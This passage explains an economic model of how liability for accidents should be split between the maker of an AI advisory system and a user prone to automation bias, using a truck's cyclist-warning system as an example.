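If the system's accuracy stays the same, shifting liability to its maker makes a biased user even less careful. The case for sharing liability therefore depends on how the maker responds.

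In the model, the maker is a monopolist and can charge users whatever the prediction seems worth to them. If users bear all the liability and judge the accuracy correctly, they will pay exactly what each improvement in accuracy is worth to society. The maker then chooses the ideal accuracy and users make the ideal effort, so full user liability is the best rule.

If biased users perceive accuracy as rising faster than it really does, they pay too much for improvements, and the maker spends too much on them. Giving the maker some of the liability then lowers accuracy towards the ideal level. Users' smaller share of liability reduces their effort, but the less accurate system increases it. Sharing liability is better than placing it all on users if it lowers social cost overall.

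When users bear all the liability, the maker invests too little if perceived accuracy rises more slowly than true accuracy. Making the maker share the liability gives it a direct reason to improve the system. But a better system makes users less careful, and the maker now pays for part of their mistakes, so there is no general rule for whether it will improve the system or make it worse.

This uncertain case may be the more common one for good systems. If a system is 90% accurate and a user thinks it is 96% accurate, its true accuracy can rise by 10 points, but the user's estimate can rise by only 4, so the estimate must rise more slowly on average if the system improves to 100% accuracy. The model therefore shows that automation bias can justify sharing liability, but it gives little support for a fixed share across all advisory systems.

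Obidzinski and Oytana also consider a negligence rule, under which the maker is liable only if the accuracy falls below a legal minimum. Courts would have to know what accuracy was achievable and worth its cost, and a minimum would not stop a maker from investing too much in accuracy. Users who distrust algorithms would check too much under full liability, which is the opposite of the problem caused by automation bias.

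The model leaves out much that matters for a truck. It has no employer to train the driver or repair the sensor. In the model, both the maker and the user can pay any damages, the victim cannot affect the risk, and the user always follows the same decision rule. The user's effort also reveals something different from the AI's prediction, whereas a truck driver looking in the mirrors is checking for a cyclist, which is also what the light indicates.

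The model's biggest omission is the warning threshold. It describes accuracy with one number, so a maker can only reduce misses and false alarms together. A real maker can also reduce misses by warning more often, which causes more false alarms. Makers who had to pay for more of the collisions with cyclists their systems missed might do this, since nobody sues over a few seconds lost to a false alarm. Drivers might then ignore more of the true warnings.
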